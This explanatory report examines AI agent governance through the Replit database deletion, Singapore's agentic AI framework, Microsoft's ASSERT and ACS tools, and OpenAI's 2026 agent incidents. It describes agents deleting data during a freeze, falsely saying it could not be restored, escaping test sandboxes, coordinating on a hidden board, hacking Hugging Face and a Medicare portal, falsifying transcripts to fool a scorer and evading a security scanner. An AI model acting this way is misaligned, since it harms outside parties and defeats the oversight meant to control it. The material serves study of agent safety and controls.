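Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement. The agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them.

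Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and improved its restore function. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says the system automatically saves the state of a project, including connected databases, as the agent works. Sawers (2025) reports that by October Replit had introduced a "plan mode" in which users can discuss a project with the agent without changing code or data.

Some of this work took much longer than the first announcement suggested. Replit shut down the shared databases of its older system on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. Its documentation still explains how to check whether an app has one.

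The new arrangement also leaves some risks. The agent can still read live customer data, so it could disclose it. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the change when publishing, Replit deletes the column's contents. SaaStr doubted that plan mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had reason to be sceptical, since he had reported on July 20 that the agent broke a new freeze within seconds.

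### Singapore's account of an agent

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched the country's framework for AI agents in Davos on January 22, 2026. According to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it was the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and has since revised it using comments from more than 60 companies. The latest version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), dates from June. The law firm Bird & Bird (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

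IMDA starts by describing the parts of an agent. A language model does the reasoning, guided by written instructions. Memory stores information from earlier work, and planning breaks a task into steps. Tools let the agent act on other systems, such as a database, and protocols are standard ways for it to communicate with tools and other agents. The agent also has controls that limit its actions and logs that record them, which make it safer.

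Lemkin put the freeze in the agent's instructions, but its tools still let it delete records. No control enforced the freeze, so it worked only as long as the model followed it.

IMDA makes a similar distinction between an agent's action space and its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself when and how to act. A coding agent that can search every file but change none of them has a small action space, even if nobody supervises it. An agent that can edit files and browse the web but needs a person's consent at each step has a large action space and little autonomy. Lemkin tried to reduce his agent's autonomy by telling it to ask first, but its action space still included deleting the live database.

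### Five harms and four levels of involvement

IMDA lists five ways an agent's actions can cause harm, and the Replit incident involved at least three. Deleting records in response to an empty query was an erroneous action, and it was also unauthorised because the agent did it during a freeze. The deletion also disrupted a connected system, a type of harm that IMDA illustrates with an agent that deletes a production codebase.

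The fourth harm is a data breach. IMDA's definition includes wrongly modifying sensitive data as well as leaking it, so the deletion might count, although nobody has reported that the records reached outsiders. The fifth harm, biased or unfair action, played no part here, but it would matter if a company used an agent to choose suppliers or applicants.

The agent's false claim about the rollback doesn't fit this list well, because it was a statement and not an action. IMDA discusses invented facts as a source of risk, mainly because they can lead an agent to act wrongly, but at Replit the danger was that the agent's claim would lead a person to do so.

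The framework also describes four levels of human involvement. They are easy to apply to this case because one of IMDA's examples is deleting a database.

| Level | When a person must approve | Deleting a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | every action | needs approval |
| Agent and human collaborate | significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | needs approval |
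| Agent operates, human approves | critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a large payment | needs approval |
| Agent operates, human observes | never, although people may check afterwards | goes ahead |

Lemkin had asked for something close to the first level. For the action that mattered most, he got the last.

### Bounding the risk

The first of the framework's four duties is to assess and limit the risk before anyone uses the agent. An organisation considers how much harm a mistake could do, which depends on things like whether the agent can access or change sensitive data and whether its changes can be reversed. It also considers how likely a mistake is, which increases with more autonomy, longer tasks and exposure to untrusted websites. Replit's agent could change live business data while choosing its own steps in a long, complicated job, so it would have been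 rated high for both harm and likelihood.

IMDA then recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs and enforcing the limits in software wherever possible. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in its instructions.

This duty would have prevented the incident, because an agent without permission to write to the live database cannot delete it, whatever the model generates. Replit adopted this solution afterwards, and SaaStr agrees that it would have protected the records.

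IMDA also recommends, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That would stop a junior employee from using an agent to open the payroll, but it would not have protected Lemkin's database, because he was entitled to delete it and so was an agent with all his permissions. Copilot Cowork has the same weakness when its user is a senior manager. In such cases, the agent needs narrower permissions than its user.

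An agent with narrow permissions cannot finish every job by itself, because it has to stop before changing the live system. Lemkin had praised Replit for taking an app from idea to launch in a single seamless flow. Separating the databases interrupts that flow only when the user publishes, and protecting customers' records is worth that interruption.

### Keeping people accountable

The second duty is to ensure that particular people are accountable for the agent and can control it. IMDA suggests that in a large organisation, leaders should decide what agents may do, product teams should build and test them, and security teams should protect them from attack. A founder who builds an app using an agent instead of a developer has none of these teams and has to rely on the platform's protections.

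The usual way to keep control is to add approval steps. Lemkin wanted to approve every change, which may be practical for one person building one app. It quickly becomes impossible for a company with many agents. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

The company would need more than ten people approving actions for eight hours a day. If it required approval for only the riskiest 1%, one employee could check those 100 actions in 50 minutes.

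Half a minute each may be too short for those 100, since they are the hardest to judge. At five minutes each, they would take a little over eight hours, still a tenth of the time needed to check everything.

Checking fewer actions can also be safer because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable in the past. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. An employee who checks everything will see about 499 harmless requests for each harmful one, and will soon get used to clicking "approve". If the employee notices only half of the harmful actions, ten get through. Now suppose the employee checks only the riskiest 100 actions, which include 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Almost one request in five deserves a refusal, so the employee has a reason to stay alert. If they catch 90% of those 18, about four harmful actions get through,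 including the two that nobody checked.

These numbers are invented, and the advantage depends on how well the company ranks the actions by risk. If the 100 it ranked riskiest included only five of the 20 harmful ones, at least 15 would get through however careful the employee was.

IMDA recommends measuring whether employees check an agent's proposals before approving them. If employees rarely reject or change proposals, or approve them very quickly, they may not be checking them properly. Neither figure proves this, because a good agent's proposals rarely need to be rejected or changed. A company could test for it by occasionally inserting a request that any attentive employee should refuse.

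The approval request must also be understandable. IMDA notes that people who use agents for vibe coding may lack the expertise to judge the code. Lemkin might have approved a destructive command without realising what it did. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, deals with this by explaining complex commands in plain language. Lemkin would have needed no technical knowledge to understand a message saying that the next step would permanently delete 1,206 executives' records from the live database.

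### Which actions should need approval

A company that can check only a few of an agent's actions has to choose them carefully. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour. Users should also be able to add their own limits, such as a maximum price.

Severity and reversibility together give a simple way to sort an agent's work. For an agent that helps run an online shop, the result might be:

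| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | correct a typing error on a product page: no approval | send a routine email to one customer: approval until the agent has proved reliable |
| **Serious harm** | take the shop offline: approval | delete all customer records: approval from a specialist, or forbidden |

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company headquartered in Singapore, did something similar with its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

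About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these with the employee who made the request, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software.

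The lowest tier also includes requests for access, which are only partly reversible, although Dayos treats them as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then someone may already have read a confidential file.

It can also be hard to tell during an incident whether an action can be undone. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but the agent had told him it was not. A company should test its backups before it classifies an action as easy to undo, and keep them where the agent cannot delete them.

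Google uses similar reasoning for its Chrome agent, which needs the user's approval before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses a password. Payments and posts can be hard to undo, because a shop may refuse a refund and other people may copy a post before its author deletes it. Using a password may do no harm by itself, but it opens an account in which the agent can do much more, so the user is in effect approving a larger action space.

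Companies can also reduce the number of permission requests by remembering earlier answers. CodeBuddy lets the agent read files freely. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. This saves time, but a command that was safe last month may not be safe today, so CodeBuddy asks again if a familiar command has a suspicious addition. At Replit, the command itself might have looked familiar, and only its target would have shown that it was dangerous.

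### Applying technical controls

IMDA's third duty covers testing, gradual release and monitoring. Before release, testers should examine the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer. They should check that it uses the right tools, follows company policy and asks for approval when required. They should also repeat the tests, because an agent may behave differently each time.

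A tester at Replit could have declared a freeze, made a query return nothing, and recorded whether the agent tried to change the database. Even one violation in several hundred runs would have shown that a written instruction was not enough to enforce a freeze. The safer design is a runtime rule, which software enforces by blocking every change until a person lifts the freeze.

Tests like this can reveal problems that nobody would notice from a single good result. Google and three Singaporean agencies tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance. It often included personal details the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to submit everything it had received. These findings suggested more specific instructions to try.

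Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, released coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its own employees, whom it could train, and allowed them only on less critical systems with limited access to data. It also blocked connections to outside tools until it had built a way to approve and monitor them. Lemkin, by contrast, went from his first prototype to an app with real business records in about a week. If he had used invented records until the app was stable, he would have lost some time from the same mistake but no real data.

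Monitoring would have helped less, because software can delete thousands of records faster than a person can read an alert. IMDA acknowledges that agents' speed makes it hard to stop an unauthorised action in time. But with a log of the agent's commands, Lemkin could have seen what had happened without having to ask the agent.

### Equipping users

The fourth duty is to give users the information and training they need. According to IMDA, people who only deal with an agent, such as customers of a company that uses one for support, mainly need to know that it is an agent, what it can do and how to reach a person. People who use an agent in their own work also need training in how agents fail.

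Lemkin belonged to the second group. He did not know that his test version and his live app shared a database, or that a rollback would restore it. If Replit had shown him on the screen that the database was shared, he might have kept real records out of the app. Knowing that a rollback would work would have spared him most of the alarm. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he does now, he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone.

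Replit's guide mentioned the rollback, but Lemkin relied on the agent. He had been talking to it for more than 100 hours, and it answered him confidently. A company that sells software to people who cannot program should expect them to ask the agent first. Giving the agent the correct documentation, as Replit then did, will probably help more users than expecting them to read it themselves.

IMDA also worries that people will lose skills as agents take over the work that used to train beginners. Many people who vibe code never had those skills. Training can teach them to doubt an agent's claims, but it cannot quickly teach them to administer a database, so this duty is a poor substitute for the first.

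### What companies report to the OECD

It is hard to know how many companies take such precautions. The best recent figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects voluntary reports from organisations on how they manage AI risks through its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. The OECD launched a second version of the framework on May 28, 2026, with more attention to small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026).

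In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on December 1, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi analysed organisations' answers about agents. Of the 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 describe how they manage these risks over a system's life. Only eight assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other software.

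That last figure is the most relevant to the Replit incident. Testers would have had to examine the whole system, not just the language model, to learn that the model would work on a database shared with a live app. Such testing does not necessarily take a large staff. One of the reporting organisations, a very small business, says it checks which tools and connections each AI product can reach and what the product could do without a person's involvement.

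The figures are based on what the organisations say they do in their own reports. An organisation may assess whole systems without mentioning it, or describe a process that its staff rarely follow. Those that volunteer to report are also likely to be more careful than the rest, so the true share of companies that check the whole system may well be lower than eight in 26.

### Dividing responsibility

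An agent usually combines the work of several organisations. IMDA's outline of the supply chain lists the model developer, the providers of platforms and tools, the builder of the agent, the deployer and the user. One organisation can have several of these roles. Replit supplied both the platform and the agent, SaaStr was the deployer, and Lemkin was the user.

Each of them could have done something to prevent or limit the loss. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions more reliably, which would help every product built on the model. But the developer could not have known which database held Lemkin's live records. Replit knew how its databases worked and could separate them for all its customers at once. SaaStr decided to put real records into an experimental app. Lemkin gave the instructions, but they were already clear, and better wording would probably have made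 little difference.

Hu and colleagues trace harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Their method also suggests that most of the responsibility lies with Replit. Separate databases would have cut the chance of losing live data in this way to almost zero, a greater reduction than any other change would have achieved. Replit was also well placed to foresee the problem, since separating development from production was standard practice. Masad came close to accepting this responsibility when he said the deletion should never have been possible.

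IMDA nevertheless holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. The executives in the database had no dealings with Replit, so if their details had leaked, they would have turned to SaaStr, which held their records. IMDA's position can still seem harsh on a customer like SaaStr.

IMDA advises deployers to protect themselves by settling in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. A large company can also insist on stricter limits. The drug company MSD, for example, prevents agents built into its suppliers' software from acting outside that software unless MSD decides otherwise. A customer on a $25 monthly plan can rarely negotiate terms. In such cases, IMDA advises using another product or giving the agent less to do, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from it.

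Masad offered Lemkin a refund after seeing his X posts about the deletion. A customer with a smaller audience might have had to rely on Replit's standard terms.

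## Microsoft's ASSERT and Agent Control Specification: turning a written policy into tests and rules

Replit fixed its agent by taking away a permission it should never have had, but most company policies are harder to enforce. Suppose an online shop's policy is that its customer service agent "may refund a customer only for a verified order and never above 200 dollars without approval". The agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so the shop has to allow the tool and control how the agent uses it.

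On June 2, 2026, Microsoft released two open-source tools, ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification (ACS). Generic benchmarks are not built around a company's own rules (Microsoft, 2026), so ASSERT generates tests from the company's written policy. ACS lets a company write runtime rules for its agents.

### From a sentence to test cases

The shop gives ASSERT its policy in plain English, along with a description of the agent, its users and its tools. A language model then turns the policy into a list of specific behaviours, in 25 categories by default. The list includes allowed behaviours, such as refunding $150 on a verified order, and forbidden ones, such as refunding $250 without approval or accepting a customer's word that an order is verified.

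People at the shop can correct this list before the next stage, and they will probably find gaps in their own policy. If a customer asks for three refunds of $90 on one order, each is under the limit but the total is $270. The policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a refund, an order or a customer. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* warns that vague specifications produce vague tests, so somebody has to decide which one it is.

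ASSERT next writes the test cases, which can be single messages or whole conversations. The shop chooses what to vary. Three amounts ($50, $200 and $201), three order statuses (verified, unverified and missing) and four kinds of customer (polite, angry, pretending to be a manager, and hiding an instruction in a delivery note) would give 36 combinations. The cases should include plenty of refund requests that the agent ought to grant.

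The software then runs the agent on each case and records its tool calls as well as its replies. An agent might tell a customer that it has asked a manager when it has already paid the money, and only the tool calls would show this. Finally, an automated judge, which is a model that grades another AI system, compares each record with the policy. It labels the result, explains why, and cites the part of the policy and the step in the conversation that support the label.

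Allowed and forbidden behaviour get separate scores. In one of Microsoft's examples, a travel-planning agent broke the policy in three of five scenarios and refused too much in two. A combined score would not have shown that the agent was both too permissive and too strict.

ASSERT's *Concepts* notes that a test can delete data or send real messages if the agent has access to live systems. The shop's tests could pay real refunds, so it should use test accounts. A less obvious risk is that a content filter on the model that writes the test cases may remove the hostile ones. The run will still finish without an error, and the shop would get a reassuring score on a test that was too easy. According to ASSERT's guide to best practices, silent failures like this are the most common kind.

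### Rules that software enforces

If the shop only put its policy in the agent's instructions, nothing would force the model to comply, as with Lemkin's freeze at Replit. Microsoft explained when it launched ACS that a model receives its instructions in the same stream of text as customers' messages, tool results and anything an attacker has planted there.

ACS works outside the model. The company writes its rules as code, in a policy language such as Rego, and uses a separate file to list when they apply. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points where rules can be checked, from the start of a session to its end. The most useful one for refunds comes just before a tool call, when the agent has proposed a payment but no money has moved.

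At that point the shop's software sends the details to ACS and gets back one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Escalate" sends the request to a person for approval. "Transform" changes the request, for instance by removing a tracking code from an email. The refund policy could produce these verdicts:

| Refund | Order status | Manager's approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
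| $150 | verified | none | allow |
| $150 | not verified | none | deny |
| $250 | verified | none | escalate |
| $250 | verified | recorded | allow |
| $250 | not verified | recorded | deny |
| any amount | missing | none or recorded | deny |

A check like this is fast. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary of the larger package that includes ACS, reports a median time of 0.012 milliseconds to check a single rule.

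The shop still has a lot to build. ACS stores nothing between calls, so it can catch the three $90 refunds only if the shop's software supplies the total already refunded. The order status must come from the shop's database, because if it came from the agent's request, the agent could get a refund approved by wrongly describing the order as verified. According to Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, ACS only returns a verdict, which the shop's software has to carry out. If the agent can also reach the payment system by another route, the rule won't stop it there.

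If an error occurs during a check, such as a missing tool name, ACS blocks the action. This protects the shop from technical errors, but not from gaps in its rules. The example rule in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* is meant to block emails to outside recipients, but it checks for only one outside domain and allows everything else by default. That is fine for a tutorial, but for payments the shop should deny by default and list what it allows.

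### Decisions that need judgement

Now suppose the shop adds to its policy that the agent must pass vulnerable customers to a member of staff. Code can compare an amount with 200 and look up an order's status, but the shop's database has no field for vulnerability. A customer who writes that her husband did all the shopping until he died last month may need help, or may just want an ordinary refund.

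ACS can first run a classifier or language model on the conversation and pass its assessment to a rule. For example, the rule might escalate whenever the classifier's estimated chance of vulnerability is above 50%. The rule always gives the same verdict for the same score, but the classifier can score a conversation incorrectly.

The shop should therefore use the score to bring in an employee, not to refuse a refund. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the employee's time instead of wrongly denying a customer a refund.

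### Test, rule, retest

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* shows the two tools used together on a demonstration agent for bank support. The bank's policy required verified authorisation before the agent could read or change the records of sensitive customers, such as VIPs.

The agent had a well-tested check for deposit accounts, but its developers added loans, brokerage and client records later, and none of those services used the check. ASSERT's test cases covered all four services and exposed the gap. The agent broke the policy on 8% of 72 test prompts. Stricter instructions reduced this to 6%, and a coded ACS rule reduced it to zero. None of the three versions refused a legitimate request.

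If the percentages refer to all 72 prompts, there were six failures before the stricter instructions and four after, which is too small a difference to show that the instructions helped. The rule's result of zero failures is more convincing because the rule gives the same verdict every time and developers can read why. The rule checks a customer's risk tier, so it also covers new services that record one. But if a record has no risk tier, the published rule treats it as "standard" and lets the agent read it, so the bank would have to make sure every service fills in the field.

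The agent's other weakness was giving in to people who claimed authority they had not proved. These requests looked normal in every field that code could check, so Microsoft tried a classifier. On 120 new cases, both the classifier and stricter instructions stopped all the violations. But with the stricter instructions, the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, mostly by refusing them. With the classifier it mishandled 27%, the same as the original agent, though that would still be a poor result for a real bank. Counting only violations would have hidden this difference between the two fixes.

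### When the judge is wrong

These percentages depend on the judge, which makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. The observed rate therefore mixes real violations with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to give a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

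true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the shop's conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is about 3.5%. In 1,000 conversations, there would be about 35 violations, and the judge would catch 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 965 acceptable conversations. Most of the 80 flags would be false alarms because acceptable conversations are much more common.

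*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, along with a confidence interval, because teams commonly report the raw figure. But the result is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. A specificity of 0.92 instead of 0.95 would put the true rate at zero, and 0.98 would put it at 6.8%. To measure specificity to within about three percentage points, people would have to grade roughly 200 acceptable conversations.

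Microsoft's own figures are not enough to make such a correction because they measure overall agreement, which combines the two kinds of mistake. In its studies, ASSERT's judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time. If reviewers found violations in 8% of conversations, a judge that passed every conversation would agree with them 92% of the time but miss every violation.

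A new rule changes the agent's behaviour and may also change the judge's error rates, which makes retesting harder. Suppose the shop's rule stops every violation, but the judge wrongly flags some of the agent's new refusals and its specificity falls to 0.92. The judge will still flag 8%, and a shop that uses the old specificity will conclude that the rule did nothing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this mistake can severely distort the estimate when the judge is weak. The shop needs people to grade a sample from each version of the agent.

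### Research on invalid scores

Some of the best criticism of automated testing comes from within Microsoft. Hanna Wallach, one of the researchers behind Fairlearn, founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) there in 2022. Microsoft Research's *STAC* describes a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists who focus on measuring AI systems' risks and abilities. Wallach and Alexandra Chouldechova, whose 2017 proof explained the COMPAS dispute, contributed to ASSERT.

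Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined attack success rates, the share of red-teaming attempts that a judge counts as successful. Companies use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both fail on half of all attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's real failures and 16% of its acceptable responses, but 90% and 30% for the second. As with COMPAS, equal overall accuracy can hide different error rates.

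The test questions can also be faulty. One published set had ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A system could get a bad safety score on these prompts by giving acceptable answers.

The number of attempts matters too. Another study compared the best of 392 responses under one method with a single response under another. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 attempts. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested its old agent ten times on each case, counted the case as failed if any attempt failed, and then tested the new agent only once per case.

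For questions like the widow's, there may be no single correct grade. Evaluators usually make each human rater choose one answer and then pick the judge that agrees with the raters most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) let raters mark every answer they considered reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 30% worse than those chosen using the multiple-answer ratings. On a task about toxic comments, the usual method ranked the best judge second from last. These results assume the multiple-answer ratings are correct, but that seems fair where a rater honestly accepts two answers. From such ratings, the shop would learn which conversations were ambiguous and could send all of them to staff.

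### Who has checked the tools

Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler test generator of its own, using five kinds of behaviour and three models. ASSERT's test cases covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and produced about 1.5 times as many results worth inspecting. Experts who reviewed 15 of its test sets found them generally well matched to the policies.

Microsoft ran these studies itself and chose the generator it compared ASSERT with. Its launch material cites no independent evaluation of ASSERT or ACS. IBM, KPMG and other companies endorse ACS on the tool's website but give no test results.

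Outside researchers could evaluate ASSERT on known incidents by giving it only the policy a company had before an incident and checking whether the generated tests would have revealed the problem. For the Replit incident, the tests would have to combine a freeze with a database query that returns no results.

### From forms to code, and from reviewers to tests

Sarah Bird's team at Microsoft built both tools. Its own work has changed in a similar way, since it now inspects engineers' code instead of relying on forms. In the bank example, an engineer asked on a form whether the agent checked authorisation could honestly have said yes, because it did so for deposit accounts. Software that traced every route to customer records would have been more likely to find the services without a check. But someone still has to ask about things the code doesn't show, such as whether a shop plans to market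 its agent to elderly customers or whether managers approve refunds without reading them.

Turing Post reports that Bird was especially concerned about coding agents. When agents finish a piece of software in two hours, a three-day human review starts to look absurd. Bird still wants human oversight but argues that it doesn't always have to be an approval step. Experts can instead put their knowledge into the tests, the monitoring or the rules for when to call a person. In Bird's view, this need not mean delegating the decision to a machine if the tests contain rigorous human expertise.

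An experienced refunds clerk at the shop could spend a day correcting ASSERT's list of behaviours and grading a sample of conversations. The shop could then apply the clerk's judgement to thousands of conversations, far more than the clerk could read. But the tests would contain only what the clerk thought of that day, while a clerk handling a live case can notice something new.

### What the tests leave out

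Suppose the agent tries to refund $250 and the rule stops it. To please the customer, the agent uses its promotions tool to issue a $250 voucher instead, which the refund rule doesn't cover. The conversation might even pass the tests, because the agent paid no refund above $200.

Microsoft acknowledges that invented conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and ASSERT does not replace monitoring or human review. A team that reruns the same cases before every release may also end up fixing only those cases. Microsoft therefore recommends testing a control on cases the team did not use to design it.

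The shop also has to watch what the agent does after launch. Turing Post describes Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its own agents. Like Singapore's framework, the plan is stricter about serious actions than about reversible ones, which staff can review afterwards. DeepMind measures how much of the agents' activity it monitors, how much of the bad behaviour it catches, and how quickly it responds.

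A voucher belongs in the reversible group if someone cancels it before the customer spends it. An employee who reads the log each day might notice that large vouchers tend to follow blocked refunds. The shop could then extend its limit to anything of value the agent gives a customer, generate new tests, and apply the rule to every tool that can issue something of value.

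## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got stuck on tests of their hacking ability and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass. OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so a review before release would not have covered it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the agents found weaknesses in shared systems that let them contact one another and go online.

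OpenAI allowed three outsiders to study what the agents did. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

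Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to reject a flag unless their records showed an honest solution. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

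In their written reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but continued because it would help other agents. A few refused. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation. An approval step does not work if an agent will accept approval from another agent that has no authority to give it.

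The investigators took no payment and had more than a thousand transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they also found that agents had falsified small parts to fool the scorer. Tracing responsibility through an agent's logs, as Hu and colleagues propose, would therefore require keeping those logs where the agent cannot change them.

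### Who was harmed, and who noticed

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and into an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

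OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The people in charge of the response did not know what the team had seen in May. Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

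Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the link only when it contacted Hugging Face about leaked credentials. OpenAI publicly confirmed its involvement on July 21. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

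OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its products. When it later ran the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But the tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,500 to 15. Even that few could matter, because a single agent's request for help was enough to start the second message board.

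OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so it was testing them on a case it already understood.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get unpublished data from a government institute, failed, and then hacked a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data.

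OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. It told Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The prime minister's office learned of the hack 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and 29 more before it wrote to the agency. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. The number of runs OpenAI had to search could partly excuse the first delay. The second is harder to defend, because OpenAI knew which agency the agent had hacked.

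OpenAI wrote that it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected.

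### Nineteen published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Companies seldom publish so many of their failures. However, the total includes only the cases OpenAI found and chose to release, so it doesn't show how often its agents misbehave.

At least one case became public through press reporting. Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

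In July OpenAI described other failures, which occurred when its staff began using a new model built for long tasks. The model took a series of steps to get around a security scanner and wrote openly that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed such failures, so the company withdrew the model from staff while it built new safeguards.

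Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents running on Anthropic's models, as well as OpenAI's, took unauthorised actions while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

### What a review before release would miss

Most of the methods companies developed for responsible AI apply before a launch. After that, a company relies partly on users to report problems. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, the customer was watching and complained publicly. Hugging Face and Services Australia were not users of the OpenAI agents involved in these incidents. They could not have read a system card for an unreleased model or agreed to take part in its tests.

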